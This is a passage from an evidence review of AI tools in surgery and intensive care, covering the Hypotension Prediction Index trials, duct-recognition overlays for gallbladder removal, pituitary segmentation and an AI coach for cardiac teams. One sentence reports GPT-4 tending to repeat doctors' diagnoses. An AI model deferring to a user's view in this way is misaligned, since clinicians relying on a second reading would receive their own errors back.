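The index usually works from a thin tube in the artery at the wrist, although a newer version uses a finger cuff. A sensor measures the pressure 100 times a second, which traces each heartbeat as a curve. The software then calculates features of the curve, such as how steeply the pressure rises when the heart contracts. According to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, the developers chose 23 features from more than 2.6 million candidates. They combined them with logistic regression, which has the general form

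score = 100 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₃x₂₃

Each x is a feature of the patient's curve, and each w is a weight learned from the records of earlier patients. The formula turns any total z into a score between 0 and 100.

The monitor shows a new score every 20 seconds. At 85, the number blinks red and an alarm sounds. If the score stays above 85 for two updates in a row, a popup appears. *Hypotension Prediction Index guided Goal Directed therapy and the amount of Hypotension* (2023) describes a second screen that helps the anaesthetist find the cause. For example, if the amount of blood pumped with each beat varies a lot as the patient breathes, the patient may need fluid. Other measurements indicate relaxed blood vessels or a weak heartbeat. The anaesthetist can then give fluid, a drug that narrows the vessels (a vasopressor) or a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. She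 can also do nothing. The protocol of one trial, *AcumenTM hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension*, expressly allowed clinicians to ignore alerts.

In this advice arrangement, the machine predicts and the anaesthetist diagnoses and treats. The trials compare anaesthetists with and without the index. They can therefore show augmentation, but not complementarity, because the index doesn't treat patients by itself.

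*Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension* (2024) describes a score of 85 as an 85% likelihood of low pressure within the next 15 minutes. But among the Amsterdam patients, only 31% of alerts at 85 stayed on until the pressure fell below 65 mmHg. That is a stricter test than low pressure at any time in the next 15 minutes, but an anaesthetist who expects 85 out of 100 alerts to come true will probably see fewer.

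### Less low pressure, but no fewer kidney injuries

Most trials measure low blood pressure with a time-weighted average. This is how far the pressure falls below 65 mmHg, multiplied by how long it stays below that level and divided by the length of the operation. For example, ten minutes at 60 mmHg in a 100-minute operation gives 0.5 mmHg.

Two trials from 2020 had different results. In the 60-patient HYPE trial, the time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.10 mmHg with the index and 0.44 mmHg without it, according to the review *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction*. In a 214-patient pilot trial by Maheshwari and colleagues, guidance from the index did not reduce low blood pressure, and clinicians gave no treatment after half of the alerts.

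The largest trial, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the index protects patients from harm. It randomly assigned patients to care with or without the index at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, all of which already had experience with it, and analysed 917 patients. In the index group, anaesthetists were supposed to act when the score exceeded 80, a lower trigger than usual. In the other group, they could use any other method, and 46% of patients had advanced monitoring of the heart's output.

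| | With the index | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 459 | 458 |
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication within 30 days | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Deaths within 30 days | 5 | 4 |
| Patients given drugs to support pressure | 89.1% | 76.9% |

None of the differences in patients' outcomes was statistically significant. The risk of moderate or severe kidney injury could have been anywhere from 46% lower to 49% higher with the index. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, which was optimistic for a tool that affects care only during surgery. Detecting a difference as small as the one they observed would take roughly 24,000 patients.

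The researchers also didn't record patients' blood pressure during surgery or how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol, so the trial can't show whether the index failed to prevent low blood pressure or prevented it without protecting the kidneys. Several of the researchers had received fees from Edwards Lifesciences, which sells the index. The company had no role in the trial, however, and a bias in the company's favour is unlikely to have produced this result.

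A meta-analysis led by the same researcher, *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025), helps to separate the two possibilities. It combined eight trials with 1,534 patients. In the seven smaller trials, patients in the index groups spent about 20 fewer minutes below 65 mmHg. But kidney injuries, complications, deaths and length of stay did not differ significantly. The kidney result mostly repeats evidence from the large trial, which supplied 917 of the 1,310 patients.

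The 20 minutes may be an overestimate. Anaesthetists knew which patients were in the index group and may have watched their pressure more closely, so the meta-analysis rated the pressure results at high risk of bias. Still, the reduction has appeared repeatedly. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial of 150 patients having lung surgery in which the index group had fewer and shorter episodes of low pressure, but five patients in that group had kidney injury, compared with three in the other group.

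The best sign of a benefit patients would notice comes from caesarean sections. In *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension*, a 2026 trial that analysed 96 women, those in the index group had much less low blood pressure and less nausea and vomiting. The women were awake, and low blood pressure can make an awake patient feel sick within minutes. Kidney injury, by contrast, has many other causes, including the operation itself and the care afterwards.

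### Late warnings and untreated alerts

One explanation for the disappointing results is that warnings come too late to be useful. The developers built the index to recognise low pressure 5 to 15 minutes ahead, but in the Amsterdam recordings the popup appeared an average of 2.6 minutes beforehand. Among intensive-care patients on kidney-replacement treatment, the average warning time was 103 seconds, according to *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* (2026). At the time of a correct alarm, these patients' pressure already averaged 63 mmHg. An injected vasopressor can take effect in two or three minutes, but fluid takes longer to run in. Short notice therefore limits an anaesthetist's options but doesn't make the alert useless.

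Anaesthetists may also fail to act. Rellum and colleagues conclude from the trials that the index generally reduces low pressure as long as enough alarms lead to treatment, and they cite the 214-patient trial to support this requirement. A redesigned version of the software shows the probable cause along with the alert, which is meant to make it easier to act. Guerra-Londono, Hand and colleagues (2025), in *Hypotension prediction index smart alerts and trends to improve compliance*, tested it on 122 patients at several hospitals. Clinicians promptly gave a treatment that agreed with the protocol after 77.1% of alerts. Half of the patients spent less than three minutes below 65 mmHg.

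That is well above the response in 2020, but the study had no control group. The clinicians knew researchers were measuring their compliance, and they might have followed the older alerts just as often. The patients may also have been less prone to low pressure. Compliance is a poor goal if many alerts are false, because an anaesthetist who acted on every alert, including the false ones, would score 100%.

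Untreated alerts could explain the result of the 2020 pilot trial, but they explain the later evidence less well. In the 917-patient trial, anaesthetists with the index gave more patients drugs to support their blood pressure, so many anaesthetists were probably responding to the alerts. In the smaller trials, low blood pressure became less common. Acting on more alerts might reduce it further, but nobody has shown that this would prevent complications.

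### Reasons to leave an alert alone

An anaesthetist who ignores an alert may be right to do so. In the Amsterdam recordings, 44% of popups and 69% of the briefer alerts were not directly followed by low blood pressure. Rellum and colleagues had to use sudden rises in pressure to guess when patients had been treated, so they may have counted some prevented episodes as false alarms. The intensive-care patients had a median of 41 alarms an hour, or about one every minute and a half, of which 23 were false. Few people could investigate that many alarms and still do the rest of their work.

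Treating a false alarm can also do harm. In a trial of 99 patients, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (2021), the index group had less low blood pressure but more high blood pressure, and received more of the vasopressor phenylephrine. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues cite studies of past patients that linked heavy use of vasopressors in place of fluid to more kidney injuries. If some of the extra drugs given in their trial were unnecessary, the harm from those drugs could have offset part of any benefit.

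An anaesthetist may also know something that the pressure curve doesn't show. Suppose the pressure is falling because the surgeon is pressing on a large vein and will let go in a few seconds. A vasopressor given now would take effect just as the pressure recovers by itself. Or the anaesthetist may have injected a drug half a minute ago that hasn't yet reached the circulation. These broken-leg cases are probably more common in an operating room than in an X-ray reading room, because the surgical team keeps changing the patient's condition.

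Researchers have not measured how often this happens with the index, and its trials did not include a review of untreated alerts like the Kenyan panel's review of AI Consult's warnings. The 2020 trial offers a hint, because patients whose clinicians received the alerts did not have less low pressure than the control group. They should have had less if clinicians had skipped only false alarms and the other alerts had prompted treatment that the clinicians would not otherwise have given in time. The clinicians therefore either ignored some useful alerts or mostly treated patients whom they would have treated anyway.

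### A plain alarm at 72

If the index mainly reflects the current blood pressure, which is already on the monitor, clinicians would often have treated the same patients anyway. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, traced this problem to how the developers selected their data. The developers took examples of coming hypotension from the minutes before the pressure fell below 65 mmHg, and examples of stable patients only from periods when it stayed above 75 mmHg.

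This selection left out everyone whose pressure was low but steady. Suppose 100 patients have a pressure of 70 mmHg, and 30 will soon fall below 65 while the rest stay at 70. In an operating room, a reading of 70 would mean a 30% risk of hypotension. In data selected by the developers' rule, the steady patients are missing, so every patient with a reading of 70 develops hypotension. A model trained on such data will learn that current pressure is an extremely good predictor. If researchers select their test data the same way, the model will also appear more accurate than it is.

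The original results also looked suspiciously accurate. A 2022 editorial, *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, noted that at one threshold the index had apparently caught 55% of episodes 15 minutes ahead without a single false alarm. Such accuracy is unlikely because bleeding and surgical manipulation are hard to foresee. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (2025) reports that in 100 patients, the rank correlation between the index and the current pressure was 0.99 in size, where 1 would mean that sorting the readings by either one gave exactly the same order.

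Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), who include several of the index's developers, replied with a new analysis in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. The original validation had worked backwards from known episodes of low blood pressure and stable periods to the earlier scores. The new analysis also worked forwards from the scores to what happened next, as an anaesthetist has to. This is a fairer way to test the finished index. But it doesn't change the data the index was trained on, and a good result in a forward test is little help to a hospital if the patient's current blood pressure predicts just as well.

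Two Dutch studies directly compared the hypotension prediction index with blood pressure alarms. In *Hypotension prediction index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (2024), an alarm set at 73 mmHg agreed with the index's alarm 97% of the time, and about a third of each method's alarms were correct. Rellum and colleagues compared several alarms using the Amsterdam recordings, which were made while clinicians couldn't see the index.

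| Alarm | Average warning | Alarms that led directly to low pressure | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or above for 40 seconds (popup) | 2.6 minutes | 56% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or above | 2.4 minutes | 31% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 70 mmHg | 1.8 minutes | 32% | 1.4% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg | 2.2 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 75 mmHg | 3.5 minutes | 20% | 3.0% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg for 40 seconds | Same as the popup | 50% | 0.5% |

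Most of the popup's advantage over a plain pressure alarm comes from its 40-second delay, which filters out brief dips, and not from its 23 features. The advantage is much smaller when the plain alarm also waits 40 seconds. Rellum and colleagues still see some reason to prefer the popup, because current monitors don't offer a delayed pressure alarm and nobody has tested one in patients. They also found that the same index score could occur at different pressures, which suggests that the shape of the curve contributes something, though it contributed little to the warnings in their data.

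This explanation fits the trials best. Anaesthetists in the control groups often worked with an alarm at 65 mmHg, which sounds only when the pressure is already low. The index gives an alert while the pressure is still around 72 mmHg, so it could easily reduce low pressure compared with usual care, even if a higher alarm setting would have done the same. Most trials also gave the index group a treatment protocol, which may have helped by itself. This does not explain why kidney injuries did not fall. Perhaps a few minutes at slightly low pressure seldom determine whether a kidney is injured.

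*Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index* (Mulder, Florax and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned randomised trial in the Netherlands. It will test whether a simple pressure alarm is no worse than the index, within a margin set in advance, at limiting how far and how long mean arterial pressure stays below 65 mmHg. The trial will assign 142 patients to an alarm that sounds when the index is above 85 or one that sounds when the pressure is below 72 mmHg. The researchers will cover part of the monitor so that clinicians don't know which alarm they are hearing, which removes the main source of bias in the earlier trials. Clinicians may ignore either alarm.

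A Taiwanese trial listed as *Comparing two methods to prevent low blood pressure during surgery* is comparing the index with an alarm at 73 mmHg in about 100 patients. Neither trial appears to have published results by early December 2026. If the Dutch trial finds the two alarms equivalent, hospitals could get the same effect by changing a setting on monitors they already own. But that trial has no group with the usual lower alarm, so it can't show that either method improves on ordinary care.

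### Studying each encounter with an alert

Trials of the index have recorded patient outcomes, and sometimes whether clinicians treated patients in response to an alert, but not why they did or didn't. Warner and colleagues propose studying that decision directly. They call it a "cognitive transaction", the moment when a clinician receives a particular output and must decide what to do for a particular patient. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no new experiment.

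They want researchers to find out why clinicians disagree with an algorithm, instead of counting every disagreement as an error. One established method is to interview the clinician soon after the event about what she saw and which earlier cases came to mind. For the index, such interviews could distinguish an anaesthetist who knew that the surgeon was about to release a vein from one who never noticed the popup. The interviews depend on memory, so researchers would still have to compare each clinician's account with the recordings.

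Warner and colleagues also propose following the same clinicians over many cases, to see whether their trust in a tool comes to match its reliability. An anaesthetist may start to ignore alerts after a month of false alarms, or stop checking them after a run of good outcomes. Hospitals could begin by recording response times and ignored alerts in the systems they already have. For clinicians with no time to interpret a prediction, Warner and colleagues suggest a coloured flag beside the vital signs, or a short message that waits for a quiet moment in the operation. A delayed message would suit a slowly rising risk of bleeding better than a fall in blood pressure expected in two minutes.

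For all of this, they recommend realistic simulations in which clinicians work under time pressure with changing patient data. In one intensive-care simulation they cite, eye tracking showed that clinicians did not reliably look more closely when the AI's recommendation was unsafe. Surveys would probably have missed this, since people can't report skipping a check if they didn't realise they had skipped it.

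Warner and colleagues argue that problems such as misplaced trust will persist however good the models become. They may be right, but the history of the index is also a reason to test the model first. If an alarm at 72 mmHg gives the same warning, a better display or better-calibrated trust will not give the anaesthetist any information beyond the blood pressure itself.

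## Guiding the surgeon's dissection in gallbladder removal

The Hypotension Prediction Index mostly repeats what the anaesthetist can already read on the monitor. Software that guides surgeons through gallbladder removal also works from an image they can already see, but surgeons sometimes misread that image and cut the wrong duct, so a second reading could be useful.

### How surgeons come to cut the wrong duct

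The gallbladder stores bile and drains through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. Surgeons usually remove it by laparoscopic cholecystectomy, working through small cuts with a camera and long instruments. They have to cut the cystic duct and the artery that supplies the gallbladder, but not the main duct. Cutting the main duct by mistake can lead to sepsis and repeated operations. Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, cite a study that linked bile duct injuries to a threefold rise in deaths within a year.

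Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put major injuries at about 0.15% to 0.36% of operations. They also cite an analysis of 252 injuries that attributed 97% mainly to a visual illusion and only a few to poor technical skill. Typically, the surgeon mistakes the main duct for the cystic duct and dissects accordingly. Inflammation, scarring, bleeding and pulling too hard on the gallbladder can distort the cues that surgeons rely on.

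Since 1995, surgeons have had a check called the critical view of safety to guard against this mistake. Before cutting anything, the surgeon clears the fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the duct from the liver and the liver itself. She also separates the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver. She should then see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. *Are YouTube Videos a Reliable Training Method for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy?* describes a scoring system in which each of these three criteria earns up to two points. With five or six points the surgeon may cut, and with fewer she should dissect further or switch to a fallback procedure.

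Surgeons often believe they have reached the critical view when they haven't. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which surgeons' notes recorded the critical view in 72% of operations, but video review confirmed it in only 35.2%.

### Colouring the video and grading the view

GoNoGoNet marks where it is safe to dissect. Madani, Namazi and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance*, 2020) trained it on 2,627 frames from 290 videos, which came from 136 institutions in 37 countries. Experienced surgeons had drawn a safe "Go" zone and a dangerous "No-Go" zone on the frames. According to *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, the Go zone lies in the hepatocystic triangle close to the gallbladder, and the No-Go zone is deeper, towards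 the main duct and the vessels entering the liver.

For each new frame, the network assigns every pixel to the safe zone, the dangerous zone or the background. The software colours the safe zone green and the dangerous zone red on the video. The colours show where the network predicts experts would have drawn the zones, and are not based on records of which cuts injured patients.

Researchers measure how well the coloured zones match the experts' drawings with the Dice score:

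Dice = 2 × (area marked by both) / (area marked by the AI + area marked by the experts)

A score of 1 means the two areas coincide, and 0 means they don't overlap. The table includes two newer models that Masino, Protserov and colleagues tested in 2024 and described in *Development, deployment and scaling of operating room-ready artificial intelligence*.

| Model and test | Safe zone | Dangerous zone |
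|---|---|---|
| GoNoGoNet, frames from the original collection | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GoNoGoNet, newly collected videos | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| U-Net, newly collected videos | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| SegFormer, newly collected videos | 0.60 | 0.76 |

GoNoGoNet also classified over 90% of pixels correctly, but that figure is misleading because most of each frame is background. On the new videos, it found only about half of the area that experts considered safe. The two newer models found more of it, but only 45% to 53% of what they coloured green lay inside the experts' safe zone. Some of the rest was probably harmless background, but a surgeon still can't assume that a green area is safe to cut.

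Mascagni's group in Strasbourg developed DeepCVS, which grades the critical view instead of marking zones. One network labels the ducts, the artery and other structures, and a second uses these labels to assess whether the surgeon has met each of the three criteria. GoNoGoNet is meant to help during the dissection, while DeepCVS can serve as a second check just before the cut. Cosma and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 71.4% for DeepCVS. This is the average of its success rates on criteria that surgeons had met and criteria they had not, so guessing would score 50%. The human standard is also imperfect, since experts often disagree about whether the triangle is clear enough.

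### When the green zone follows the instrument

A model's second reading is most useful if its errors differ from the surgeon's. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model may share the surgeon's errors, because it can learn to mark the area around the instrument as safe without recognising the anatomy. Surgeons mostly dissect in the safe zone and point the light at it, and 2,473 of the 2,627 frames used to develop these models show an instrument.

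To test this, the researchers looked for pairs of frames where the instrument had moved but the tissue had barely changed. A model that relied only on anatomy would have coloured both frames alike, but the colours changed with the instrument. The researchers also artificially brightened parts of the image. When they brightened an area inside the predicted safe zone, the model could relabel as safe about 5% of the pixels it had marked as dangerous.

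If a trainee starts dissecting in the wrong place, the green zone may move towards her instrument and appear to confirm her mistake. GPT-4 had a similar fault in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where it tended to repeat the doctor's diagnoses.

Protserov and colleagues reduced the problem by pasting pictures of instruments into random places in the training images. This made the model's predictions 4 percentage points more consistent on average and 9 points more consistent in the worst cases. Random changes in lighting reduced the 5% to 1.5%. However, a consistent model can still be wrong, and no surgeon used the corrected models in this study.

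Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023) ran GoNoGoNet on videos of 11 operations in which the surgeon had injured a bile duct, and Cosma and colleagues report the comparison with 11 operations without injury. Surgeons in the injury group worked outside the green zone more often. But some of the movements that caused the injuries were inside the zone, so staying within it would not have prevented every injury.

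### What the surgeon knows that the video does not show

The camera records only the surface of the tissue. The surgeon can also feel, through the instrument, that a layer which should peel away easily is stuck. She may know that the patient has had several attacks of inflammation, or that a scan showed an unusually placed duct. These facts can create broken-leg cases, in which the overlay looks reasonable but the surgeon has good grounds to ignore it. A hospital could give a model the scan and the medical history, but the feel of the tissue is tacit knowledge and much harder to supply.

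Much of a surgeon's skill lies in noticing when routine is no longer enough. The Toronto surgeon Carol-anne Moulton and her colleagues interviewed experienced surgeons and watched them operate. They use the phrase "slowing down when you should" for the shift from largely automatic work to deliberate attention. Surgeons plan some of these shifts before the operation, for steps they expect to be difficult, and make others when something looks or feels wrong. A green overlay could interfere with the unplanned shifts if it reassures a surgeon who was about to stop and look again, though a red one could prompt her to slow down.

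The surgeon may also have to change the plan if severe inflammation makes it impossible or unsafe to reach the critical view. She can then leave part of the gallbladder behind, open the abdomen or call a colleague. In *How Does AI Augment Surgeon Judgment and Creative Thinking Skills?*, the surgeons Weiman and Behrman (2026) doubt that a computer could recognise when a procedure is beyond its ability and abandon it. This is their opinion rather than a finding, and software can already do a small part of this job. In one study of 40 operations, a model did not confirm the critical view in any of the six cases where the surgeon had not reached it. *The digital scalpel* attributes the surgeon's failure to reach the view in those cases to inflammation or distorted anatomy.

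Six cases are too few to rely on, though. A model that wrongly confirmed one unsafe view in four would still get all six right about 18% of the time. The researchers also compared the model with the operating surgeons' own judgment, which the video reviews suggest is often too generous.

### From video clips to operating rooms

Sonoda and colleagues tested whether an overlay improves surgeons' decisions, though only on video. Their system, developed at Keio University in Tokyo, marks an "alert zone" below a line between two landmarks on the liver and the start of the cystic duct. Japanese guidelines for inflamed gallbladders advise surgeons to stay on the safe side of this line. The system colours the alert zone green, the colour GoNoGoNet uses for safety, so a surgeon who switched between the two systems could make a dangerous mistake.

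Ten trainees, most of whom had performed dozens of gallbladder removals, watched ten-second clips from ten operations and answered a question about where to make the first incision. Each trainee saw half of the clips with the overlay and half without. They chose correctly in 58% of their answers without it and 90% with it, which is 29 and 45 correct answers out of 50. In a second test, they recognised the contour of the gallbladder 70% of the time without the overlay and 92% with it. (The paper's discussion gives slightly different figures, but the gains are similar.)

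This is augmentation, and the effect is large for such a small study. However, the overlay drew the guideline's boundary, and the question tested whether trainees would respect that boundary, so the result may mainly show that trainees can follow a line on a screen. They also didn't have to operate while looking at the overlay. The researchers excluded patients with moderate or severe inflammation, the cases where surgeons most need help.

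Cosma and colleagues describe another video experiment, in which overlays changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers. Of these changes, 70% made the answer safer. The other 30% were wrong or useless, as with the endoscopists who gave up correct diagnoses.

In November 2021, Mascagni and colleagues ran DeepCVS live during three gallbladder removals in Strasbourg, together with programs that recognised the instruments and the stage of the operation. The system analysed about 60 frames a second without a malfunction, and the patients went home the same day. The researchers hid its output from the surgeons so that it couldn't affect their decisions. The test therefore showed that the software runs fast enough for live surgery, but it didn't test whether surgeons operate better with it.

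Surgeons did see the output of SurgSmart, a Chinese platform that grades the critical view. *Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) reports its use in three hospitals between May and October 2024. Scores for the critical view rose significantly in all three, and 15 of the 18 surgeons improved. This is the best evidence so far from routine operations, but the study compares the same hospitals before and after installation. Surgeons may have dissected more carefully because they knew somebody was grading them, or because the project reminded them of the three criteria.

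SurgSmart's grades are also less reliable than they seem. It judged the three criteria correctly 91%, 86% and 73% of the time. But if surgeons meet a criterion in only one video in ten, a program that always answers "not met" is right 90% of the time. In an earlier study of SurgSmart, the full critical view appeared in only 4.33% of 431 videos. SurgSmart scored 0.67 to 0.72 out of 1 on a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.

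In a randomised study of 18 surgeons from ten hospitals, some received AI-assisted coaching between operations. Their rate of achieving the critical view rose from 11% to 78%, a significant improvement compared with surgeons who studied by themselves, according to the *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures*. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the SurgSmart comparison. The result also suggests that surgeons may benefit from AI without an overlay during the operation, although 18 surgeons is a small group.

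The University Health Network in Toronto is running the first known randomised trial of live guidance for this operation. According to the trial's registration, *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, 10 surgeons or senior trainees will each operate on five patients, either with two AI models or in the usual way. One model guides the dissection and the other helps with the critical view. Surgeons can switch between them or turn them off. Experts who don't know which operations used AI will then judge from recordings whether the surgeon reached the critical view. The trial was still enrolling patients according to its latest listing, and no results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

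The trial assigns surgeons rather than patients, so it compares only about five surgeons with five others, and one unusually careful surgeon could affect the result. It is also far too small to measure injury rates. If major injuries occur in 0.3% of operations, 50 operations will most likely produce none. A trial would need roughly 31,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate.

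No study has shown that AI guidance reduces bile duct injuries, though reaching the critical view more often should prevent some. Cosma and colleagues searched the literature up to 15 August 2026 and found no patient benefit of any kind in the 39 studies they examined in detail. Twenty-four of these studies tested a model only on stored images or videos from its original setting.

### Why novices gained more than experts

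The trainee pilot included no experienced surgeons, who might respond to an overlay differently. *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* (Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues, 2024) compared trainees with experienced surgeons in an operation that also depends on reading a video image. Surgeons reach pituitary tumours by going through the nose and opening the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland. The carotid arteries, which supply the brain, run close by on both sides.

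Twenty-four people from one London hospital outlined the sella on six still images, then saw the AI's outline and could change their own. The table gives the Dice scores, as percentages, against outlines that the hospital's neurosurgeons had agreed on.

| Six participants in each group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 66.2 | 78.9 |
| Junior trainees | 72.1 | 80.1 |
| Intermediate trainees | 71.6 | 76.3 |
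| Experts | 73.4 | 74.5 |

With AI, the students scored higher than the experts. Khan and colleagues suggest two reasons. The more convincing one is that the experts trusted the AI less, because they left their outlines unchanged in 61% of cases. The other, that the experts had little room to improve, doesn't fit their data well. The experts started only about one point above the junior trainees, and two consultants who outlined the same images independently had an agreement score of 85.2. The AI lowered experts' scores on 16.7% of images and students' scores on 22.2%, so the experts avoided some harm but also missed most of the benefit.

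The study can't show that the experts were wrong to resist. The AI was trained on outlines drawn by the same hospital team that set the standard, so participants who copied it also copied that team's conventions about where the sella ends. Every expert outline already included the centre of the sella, which may matter more for a safe opening than its exact edge. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the image.

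The same group has since used a newer model in live surgery, as reported in *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026). The study enrolled eight patients. The system worked in six, but a start-up fault stopped it before surgery in the other two. The surgeon used a foot pedal to call up the outline on a second screen, mostly just before opening the sella, and could also display the model's confidence as a percentage. This setup suits the way experts slow down because the surgeon decides when to consult the system.

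The researchers saw no significant distraction and no complications caused by the AI, but the trial had one lead surgeon and no comparison group, so they could not test whether the AI improved the operations. In tests before the trial, the model had found 88% of the sella's area but less than 14% of the area of the carotid arteries. The researchers kept retraining it and added the arteries to the display during the trial. An incomplete outline of an artery could be worse than none if a surgeon assumes the unmarked area is safe.

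### General models and surgical instruments

All these systems are small models trained for a particular operation. A large vision-language model, which can answer questions about almost any image, would be easier to adapt to new operations. Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room* describes a 2026 test of such models on 66 videos of neurosurgery. The models recognised surgical instruments far less accurately than people without surgical training, who were nearly perfect. YOLOv12-m, a specialised model with 26 million parameters, also outperformed every large model tested, although those had billions.

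The article doesn't name the large models, so the result may not hold for models released since. Surgeons don't need help recognising the instrument in their own hand. The weakness matters more for programs that review videos after surgery, because they have to identify what the surgeon was doing at each moment.

Grading the critical view is harder than naming an instrument because it requires combining several visual clues. *Sum-of-Checks* (2026) describes a way to help general models do this. For each of the three criteria, the model answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions that reflect how experts reason, and briefly justifies each answer. A formula then adds up the answers, giving more weight to the more important questions. A surgeon who disagreed with the grade could look for the wrong answer, which she can't do with an area marked in green.

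## Machines inside surgical and intensive-care teams

An overlay on the surgeon's screen does not help when a colleague is following a different plan. A heart operation needs surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and a perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine, and each sees only part of what is happening. Zenati, Dias, Unhelkar and their colleagues call their program for detecting mismatches between team members' plans an "AI coach". According to MRCAS Lab's *An AI Coach for Enhancing Teamwork in the Cardiac Operating Room*, it would use data from several kinds of sensors to monitor the team and give feedback during surgery.

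### One request, two plans

Wietzorrek, Craenen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic patterns of communication and workload during cardiac surgery*, recorded 24 heart operations in Groningen, the Netherlands, with 7 to 14 people in the room. The team talked most about the operation when connecting the patient to the heart-lung machine and when disconnecting them. During disconnection, heart-rate recordings indicated that surgeons and anaesthetists had a higher workload than perfusionists.

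That busy phase is also when the team gives protamine to reverse the blood thinner, heparin. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses this step as an example of a mismatch in what team members expect. The surgeon asks a trainee anaesthetist for protamine and expects him to give it over 5 to 10 minutes, because some patients have a life-threatening reaction to it. But anaesthetists always give heparin in a single dose, so the trainee may assume that protamine works the same way. The surgeon has started removing the tubes that connected the patient to the machine, and she can't see the syringe behind the drape. The perfusionist may be watching his machine and the nurse the surgeon's hands. Unless somebody mentions how fast to give the drug, they can all wrongly believe that they share a plan.

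In one operation, a trainee gave the whole dose of protamine at once by mistake, even though a senior anaesthetist was supervising. Zenati's laboratory recorded signs of overload before the error.

Harari, Dias and colleagues, in *Misalignment of Cognitive Processes within Cardiac Surgery Teams*, interviewed three surgeons, three anaesthetists and three perfusionists about the 14 steps of a bypass operation to find where such mismatches are most likely. For each step, they counted how often each profession mentioned a type of thinking, such as making a decision, and took the difference between professions. The largest gaps between surgeons and anaesthetists were 12 mentions, when the team clamps the aorta and stops the heart, and 10, when the surgeon stitches the grafts.

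However, these scores don't measure disagreement. If a surgeon and an anaesthetist each mention protamine once, but the surgeon says to give it slowly and the anaesthetist says to give it all at once, the score is zero. Surgeons also have good reason to think more about stitching than anaesthetists do, so the method may mostly identify steps where the professions have different jobs.

### Inferring a plan from behaviour

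The coach can't observe what people believe, so Seo and colleagues infer it from what they do. For each team member, their program calculates

P(plan | actions) ∝ P(plan) × P(first action | plan) × P(second action | plan) × …

where each action's probability also depends on the situation at the time. The program picks the most probable plan for each person and reports a mismatch if the plans differ.

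Seo and colleagues assumed that a trainee who understands the task talks to the surgeon more. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that half of all trainees have the wrong plan. In each minute before the request, a trainee with the right plan has a 60% chance of speaking to the surgeon, and one with the wrong plan has a 30% chance. The probability of two silent minutes is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for a trainee with the right plan and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for one with the wrong plan. After two silent minutes, the probability that the trainee has the wrong plan rises from 50% to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.16), or about 75%.

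The program was tested on 300 computer-generated operations, with no real people. The trainee had the wrong plan in 155 of them. The program detected 119 of these mismatches (76.8% recall) when the surgeon asked for protamine, before the trainee had given any. In a second simulation, a nurse might fetch a scalpel when a colleague had asked for sutures. The program could use the nurse's path through the room to detect such mismatches, and its recall was 75.9% five steps after the request.

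Recall measures the share of real mismatches a program catches, so it doesn't count false alarms. In the protamine simulation, the program was right in 66.3% of all cases, or about 199. It caught 119 mismatches, so the other 80 or so correct answers came from the 145 teams that shared a plan, and it must have raised false alarms for about 65 of those teams. About half the simulated teams had a mismatch, but far fewer trainees would have the wrong plan in real operations. If one in 100 did, a program with the same error rates would catch about 8 of the 10 mismatches in 1,000 operations and needlessly interrupt about 440 teams. Adjusting the program to account for how rare the mistake is would reduce the false alarms, but the program would also miss more mismatches.

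Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when a life is at stake, but a team that the coach interrupts in almost half of its operations would probably stop listening, even though one unnecessary question takes only a few seconds. Anaesthetists already leave many blood-pressure alerts untreated.

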